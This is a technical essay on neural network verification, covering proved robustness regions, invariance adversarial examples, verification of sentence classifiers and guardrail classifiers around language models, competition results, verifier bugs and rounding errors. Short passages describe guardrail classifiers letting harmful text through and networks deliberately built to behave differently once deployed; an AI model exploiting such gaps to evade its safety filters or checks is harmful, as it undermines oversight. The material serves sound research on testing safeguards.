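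A weaker global requirement compares scores instead of labels. It allows the label to change between two close inputs, as long as each label's score changes by no more than a small amount d. In the one-input network whose label changes at 4/3, the scores at x = 1.33 are 5.32 for A and 5.33 for B. At x = 1.34 they are 5.36 and 5.34. The label changes from B to A, but neither score changes by more than 0.04, so this pair passes if d is 0.05.

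This version can hold at a class boundary, but it does not show whether the boundary is in the right place. The value of d also means little by itself, because dividing all the scores by 1,000 leaves every label the same and makes the requirement 1,000 times easier to meet. The user still has to choose d and find regions where the property is likely to hold.

Another option is to let the network answer "unsure" and require only that two close inputs never get different definite labels. Every path from ice to water must then pass through a strip of "unsure" answers at least e wide. A network can meet this requirement, but only by answering "unsure" on some inputs whose true label is clear.

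### When the true label changes inside a proved region

A proved region can also be too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what they call invariance adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that people see something different but the network's label stays the same. In one, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but overly robust networks still label it 3.

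Suppose the nearest image of any other digit is 0.3 away from a certain picture of a 3. A proof that the network outputs 3 everywhere within 0.4 of the picture then guarantees that the network mislabels that other digit. A proof at a radius of 0.2 avoids this, but it leaves out some 3s that are farther away, such as the same 3 with its strokes shifted, and the network may mislabel those. No radius avoids both problems if some images of other digits are closer than some images of the same digit.

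A better measure of distance would help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with its own true label than to any input with a different one. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify every input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

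Common distances are poorly aligned with human perception. Replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in L2 distance, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

For handwritten digits, an L-infinity radius of 0.5 is too large to make sense. If each pixel runs from 0 to 1, a box of that radius around any image contains the grey image in which every pixel is 0.5. The boxes around a 3 and an 8 therefore overlap, so no network can label both digits correctly and be robust at this radius on both. Some published defences aim for a radius of 0.4, just below this limit.

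Tramèr and colleagues tested one of these, a digit classifier with a proved accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. This means that for 87% of test images, the network labels the image correctly and provably gives the same label to everything within 0.4 of it. That label is correct for the whole region only if the true label doesn't change within it.

To find altered images that people would label differently, the researchers wrote a program that searches for a training image of another digit similar to the test image, rotating and shifting the training images slightly to bring them closer. It then moves the test image toward the best match as far as the radius allows. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand, under the same limit, until they looked like another digit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered images. An alteration counted as successful if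 at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

At a radius of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37 of 100 images, and 88% of the handmade images succeeded. At 0.3, these rates fell to 21% and 26%. People agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

On the 100 images made by the program at 0.4, the network with the proof gave the original test label 96% of the time, but agreed with people on only 63% (60% in the introduction to the same work). On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof is mathematically correct, but it is a mistake to take its guarantee that the label stays the same as a guarantee that the label stays right.

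The test proves that a person with an image editor can easily find images inside the radius whose true label has changed. The percentages do not estimate how much of a typical region is wrong, because Tramèr and colleagues looked specifically for such images. A network that never changed its label on these handmade images would get roughly 12% by construction.

More robust networks did worse on images that had changed people's answers. At a radius of 0.3, a classifier with no defence agreed with people on 33% of these images, and an adversarially trained one agreed on none. This test used few images, but a larger experiment with networks trained at different radii showed the same trend, starting at radii below 0.1.

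Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because the standard digits are centred and straightened, with large gaps between classes. A network can use features that work only on this tidy data. For example, the number of bright pixels is generally a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but it is fairly informative in this dataset, and changes of 0.4 per pixel do not destroy the correlation. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

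The usual radii are smaller for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work which found that changes of 25/255 could reliably mislead people about small colour photographs, and that changes of 16/255 could make a cat look like a pattern on a shower curtain. They expect the same trade-off to appear on photographs once networks become robust at larger radii. The leaderboard radii of 4/255 and 8/255 are below both figures, but that alone does not prove that the true label is constant within them.

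### A misread 1 and a disputed 7

A network can mislabel every image in a region even when all the images share the same true label. This probably happens in the box that Gopinath and colleagues computed around a misread 1, where the network labels every image 2. The box is a proof if the user asks whether the network always gives the label 2 there, but the original image is already a counterexample if the user asks whether the network gives the true label, 1.

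Gopinath and colleagues describe the other images in the box as similarly misclassified, which assumes that people would also read them as 1s. They suggest drawing new images from the box to understand the mistake and retrain the network. This is a sensible use of a proved region, but someone has to look at the images first, because retraining on mislabeled images could harm the network.

In the other case, the dataset itself may be wrong. Geng and colleagues show a test image that is labelled 7 in the dataset but follows the pattern they verified for the digit 1. The network is certain to label any image that follows this pattern as a 1, but the proof does not show whether the network's label or the dataset's label is wrong. Geng and colleagues suspect the dataset, because they found several such images that look alike to people, and that the network also treats as similar, despite having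 different labels.

The paper's own counts are hard to square with the example of the disputed 7. The pattern for 1 was proved with a tolerance of 0.99, and no test image of another digit follows it at that setting. Eight follow the looser pattern at 1.00, but that pattern has counterexamples. The disputed 7 may be one of those eight, or it may come from the second network in the experiments.

### Proved regions for sentences

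True labels are harder still to control in text. Unlike an image, a sentence isn't made of numbers that can be changed slightly, so an embedding model first turns it into a list of numbers, which the classifier takes as input. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives one label to a whole region of such lists, but most points in the region don't correspond to any sentence. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a ball around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence.

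In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied this with two small classifiers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a human or a machine, which some proposed laws would require chatbots to answer truthfully. The other recognises requests for medical advice. Both classifiers take each sentence as a list of 30 numbers.

They compared cubes, in which every number can change by the same amount, with boxes that they fitted around a sentence and several variants of it. To make the variants, they introduced typing errors, deleted or reordered words, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. The table gives results for the human-or-machine questions, in each case for a network trained to be robust on regions of that type:

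| Region around each sentence | Regions proved | New variants that fall inside a region |
|---|---|---|
| cube, changes up to 0.005 | 98% | 2% |
| cube, changes up to 0.05 | 18% | 38% |
| box fitted to changes of words | 45% | 48% |

(The figure of 98% comes from a different verifier, one that generally proved fewer regions than the verifier behind the other two.)

Small cubes are easy to prove but nearly useless, because they contain almost no other sentences. The fitted boxes have about the same volume as the larger cubes but do better on both measures, so shape matters as well as size. The last column counts both proven and unproven regions, so the share of variants in a proven region may be below 48%.

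A region that contains more sentences may also contain some with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which a language model rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The second sentence is not a question about what the chatbot is, but if it falls inside a proved region, the classifier is certain to treat it as one. They call this an embedding error.

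Some of these errors arise when the program draws the region, because the box has to enclose all the variants, including any that no longer deserve the original label. Two people checked 50 of the language model's rephrasings for each dataset. One judged that 78% of the human-or-machine questions and 88% of the medical questions still deserved the original label, while the other judged that 70% and 74% did. Simple edits to letters and words kept the label more often, in 85% to 98% of cases. The two people often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label, so the true label is uncertain for many of them.

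A classifier trained to be robust on the boxes caught more of its target questions but also raised more false alarms. For the human-or-machine questions, the share it caught rose from 91% to 99%, while the share of flagged sentences that were such questions fell from 96% to 85%. With a larger embedding model, that second share fell from 97% to 60%. This resembles the result with the digits, where training for larger regions made networks insensitive to changes that mattered.

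Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the label. If a filter blocks dangerous requests, a harmless sentence inside a region proved "dangerous" is an inconvenience, but a dangerous sentence inside a region proved "safe" gets through with an apparent guarantee. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the regions for the class the filter must catch, and recommend reporting embedding errors alongside the share of regions proved.

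The method has since become part of the field's standard tests. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark called safeNLP in the 2026 competition, and it uses the same kind of box in 30 dimensions. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies a similar idea to three guardrail classifiers, which detect harmful text around a language model. It encloses the internal representations of known harmful texts in one box. Because a single box includes too much, it also divides the texts into clusters and fits a smaller box to each, much as DeepSafe did with images.

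The verifier found counterexamples in all three classifiers, whether it used one box or several. *Beyond Red-Teaming* concludes that none of the classifiers gives a strict guarantee over harmful text. The counterexamples are weaker evidence of real errors than this conclusion suggests. The verifier checks only the last stage of each classifier, so a counterexample is a list of internal values that perhaps no text can produce. Even if some text does produce those values, it may be harmless, and then the classifier was right to let it through.

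## Which networks can be verified, and does the proof hold when they run?

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the best overview of the networks that verifiers can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, which are groups of related questions. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, and the main track asked 3,373 questions about 467 networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 59% of the properties, refuted 35% and left 6% undecided. Its results on five of the benchmarks were:

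| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| digits and small photographs | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
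| generated camera images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

(Parameters are a network's weights and constants.)

The last row has the largest networks in the table, but only five inputs vary, which makes verification much easier. The largest network in the competition, a photograph classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 numbers per picture. It came with only 18 questions, and in some of them only one pixel could change. The benchmark's designers shrank the two vision transformers to at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible, whereas large language models have billions.

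The overall shares don't measure the success rate for ordinary networks. Small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs account for almost a third of the questions, which makes the total look better. The 100-class benchmark has the opposite effect because it excludes every question that a basic linear bound could prove.

Memory is one reason for the limit. For a digit classifier with about 1.5 MB of weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that branch and bound needed about 1.5 GB just for the adjustable slopes of its linear bounds. The program keeps separate slopes for each neuron in thousands of subproblems at once. Splitting the weights between two graphics processors cut peak memory by 34% to 39% when computing linear bounds on wide networks, but saved no memory during branch and bound.

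Running time also limits which networks can be verified. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* that running times tend to become prohibitive near the decision boundary. They reused the search tree from one verification query to start the next, even when the input or the network had changed, and this settled some queries that had previously timed out.

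### When the verifier is wrong

The 2026 organisers ran the network on every counterexample the tools returned to check that it was real. A false proof is much harder to expose, because someone has to find a counterexample that the verifier missed.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the main track. Agate, a tool still in early development, gave 955, and its developer says a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. A correct answer adds 10 points and an incorrect one subtracts 150, so developers have a strong reason to avoid errors.

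These counts can miss false proofs. SobolBox, for example, samples a region, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if it finds no violation of the property. Its developer calls these results unsound. On the 21 questions about generated camera images, it claimed two proofs where a counterexample existed and lost points for both. It also got credit for nine proofs, although α,β-CROWN proved only eight of the 21 properties and refuted twelve. One of the nine must therefore concern the question α,β-CROWN left open. That answer may well be right, but it earned points only because nobody refuted it.

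Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on problems with known answers. It contains 206 planted counterexamples that attacks fail to find. If a verifier claims a proof for a region that contains one, the verifier has a bug. Three of the four verifiers they tested gave false proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

The first two tools failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified all nine regions as robust. Both tools computed their bounds with the same software library, which assumed that each window starts where the previous one ends. The windows in these networks did not, and the library gave no warning. Agreement between the two tools would therefore have been poor evidence that either was right. The library's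 developers have since fixed the error.

The 2023 version of Marabou claimed proofs for 29 of 30 regions in two vision transformers and a network with a smooth activation function. Its developers suspect that its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, caused the error, but the exact cause is unknown. Marabou had also claimed a proof for every question in a transformer benchmark at the 2023 competition. No other tool found a counterexample in that benchmark, so comparing the tools' answers could not reveal the problem.

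No verifier returned an incorrect result for the fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. This is somewhat reassuring for the most common kind of network, although a limited set of tests can't rule out every bug.

The competition now has a version of SoundnessBench and another benchmark with known answers. The second turns 100 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution, into networks, using a construction like the one Katz and colleagues used to show that verification is NP-complete.

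### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record its reasoning in a certificate, which a separate program then checks. The two-input example from Anderson and colleagues shows how this works. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the proof has two cases. When the first neuron is on, B's margin over A is 2.1 − 2·x1 + 5.7·x2, so a counterexample would need

2.1 − 2·x1 + 5.7·x2 ≤ 0.

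The limits on the inputs give 2·x1 ≤ 2 and −5.7·x2 ≤ 0. Adding the three inequalities cancels both inputs and leaves 2.1 ≤ 2, which is false, so this case contains no counterexample. When the neuron is off, a counterexample would have to satisfy 4.1 − 0.3·x2 ≤ 0. Adding 0.3·x2 ≤ 0.3 leaves 4.1 ≤ 0.3, which is also false.

The certificate consists of the split on the first neuron and the multipliers for each case, which are 2 and 5.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The checker confirms that the two cases cover everything and then does the additions, using exact fractions if necessary. It doesn't have to search, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities like these has no solution.

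The certificate must include multipliers for every case in the proof, and a hard proof may have millions of cases, whereas a counterexample is always a single input. This difference in size is probably unavoidable because verification is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no short, easily checked proof for every "no" answer.

The checker also has to derive the equations directly from the network file. If it took them from a verifier that had parsed a pooling layer incorrectly, it would accept a correct proof about the wrong network.

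Zhou and colleagues point out that proof-producing verifiers work only with a particular base verifier, so they can't be used to test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe certificates for every proof as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Why the order of additions matters

Even a correct proof usually concerns a network that computes with exact numbers. Real computers round. A 32-bit number has room for 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and a 64-bit number has room for 53, or about 16. Above 2^24, which is 16,777,216, the 32-bit format has no odd numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and the result of a three-number sum depends on the order:

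(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums like these to distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result that the deployed program can produce. Many verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

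This does not guarantee the second. A verifier that adds the three numbers in the second order never rounds, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1. A program that adds them in the first order returns 0, which is outside those bounds. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the exact sum is also 1.

Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier computes them with the program's precision, rounding rule and order of additions. They also prove that there is no such guarantee when the order can vary. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest before adding them does not solve the problem, and they suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest sum is NP-hard.

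In practice, the order of addition often varies. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. The hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together can all change the split.

### Networks that behave differently on different computers

To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. One labelled 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another did the reverse. A third was sensitive to the order of additions. On the same graphics processor with the same software, it scored 0.11% when processing one image at a time and 98.11% when processing ten at a time.

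A practically sound verifier should not call any of these networks robust, since each gives wrong labels in some possible environment. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in a total of ten configurations on 100 images:

| What changes the network's behaviour | Configurations that covered it |
|---|---|
| precision | 0 of 10 |
| order of additions, easiest case | 10 of 10 |
| order of additions, harder case | 4 of 10 |
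| order of additions, hardest case | 0 of 10 |

The verifiers included β-CROWN, which the current competition winner builds on. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder case to luck, since those verifiers happened to use wider intervals or a different order. The failures in the last row are less worrying than the others because that network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, although the order that would make it misbehave is possible.

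These networks were deliberately designed to fail, so the results do not suggest that an ordinary classifier's accuracy will collapse on a different computer. A standard bound shows how large the effect can be. Whatever the order, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) × u × S,

where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006, for 32-bit numbers. For 784 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.005. In the three-number sum, S is about 33.5 million and the bound is 4, which leaves plenty of room for an error of 1.

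Later layers can magnify these errors, so a full calculation has to track them through the network. If the proved margin is larger than the total possible error, the proof holds for every order of additions. To give an idea of the typical size, results changed by about 0.00000003 when Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the bound calculation for a small network between two graphics processors.

Even tiny errors matter when two scores are almost equal. Szász and colleagues cite earlier work that produced adversarial examples just by changing the order of operations. The competition has the same difficulty with counterexamples. Its organisers recompute the scores with one fixed version of a standard program. If a counterexample breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but they do not use it to penalise another tool's proof. Earlier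 editions also applied a tolerance to the limits of the region, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct.

The danger is greater when the network comes from a supplier the user does not trust. A proof about exact arithmetic then offers little protection, because the supplier may have designed the network to behave differently once deployed.

One remedy is to fix the hardware, software, precision and order of additions, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Another is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers and makes rounding errors easier to bound. Szász and colleagues mention both but do not offer a practically sound verifier. Running attacks on the deployed program itself also helps, because any counterexample they find is real, however the program rounds.

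### Guarantees from random samples

Statistical methods can provide weaker guarantees for networks too large to verify. They only need to run the network, so its size matters much less. Two of the 2026 competition tools, NNV and n2v, offer one such method, conformal prediction.

In its simplest form, the program draws n random inputs from a region and records the lowest margin. The margin of one more random input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 margins, so the chance that it falls below the recorded minimum is at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.1% with 999 samples.

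This guarantee applies to random inputs, and adversarial examples are not random. An attacker chooses changes that add up, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. A region can pass the statistical test and still contain an adversarial example for every image in it.

Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, gives a guarantee for every input within a certain distance. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and one label wins with a probability p above 1/2. The vote then gives the same label everywhere within an L2 distance of

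σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst case, a flat decision boundary. If the boundary is at distance d, a noisy copy stays on the same side as the input with probability p = Φ(d/σ). So p determines d, and the vote can't change until the input has moved that far.

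The program has to estimate p from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.95 when σ is 0.25. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It applies only to the vote, so getting the guarantee requires running the network many times for each input. The network on its own may still have adversarial examples within that radius.

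### Rules tested only on data

Rules learned from neuron values can also be applied to large models without a proof. Gopinath and colleagues used Prophecy on CLIP, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, and tested the rules on held-out photographs without trying to prove them.

The two rules they report were both perfect on the training photographs:

| Prediction | Training photographs that satisfy the rule | Precision in training | Precision on test photographs | Share of all test photographs with that outcome |
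|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is correct | 277 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| CLIP is incorrect | 21 | 100% | 36% | 33% |

Neither rule did noticeably better than guessing. The second was right about four of the 11 test photographs it flagged (36%), while CLIP got 49 of all 149 wrong (33%). These results do not support Gopinath and colleagues' view that the rules show potential for capturing what drives the model's behaviour.

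The perfect training scores are not surprising, given that the tool could choose from 263,168 neuron values. A random yes-or-no test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving the desired answer on all ten photographs. Out of 263,168 such tests, about 257 would do so by luck.

The test set also overrepresented CLIP's mistakes. CLIP classified 98% of the full collection of 5,173 photographs correctly, but the test set included all 97 photographs that it misclassified and only 400 that it classified correctly. On the full collection, a rule with no predictive value would be right about 98% of the time when it predicted that CLIP was correct, so it could easily be mistaken for a good one.

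More test data would expose a bad rule, but it could not prove that a rule always holds. A rule that held on every new photograph might still fail on other kinds of photographs, or on images that an attacker had altered to satisfy it.
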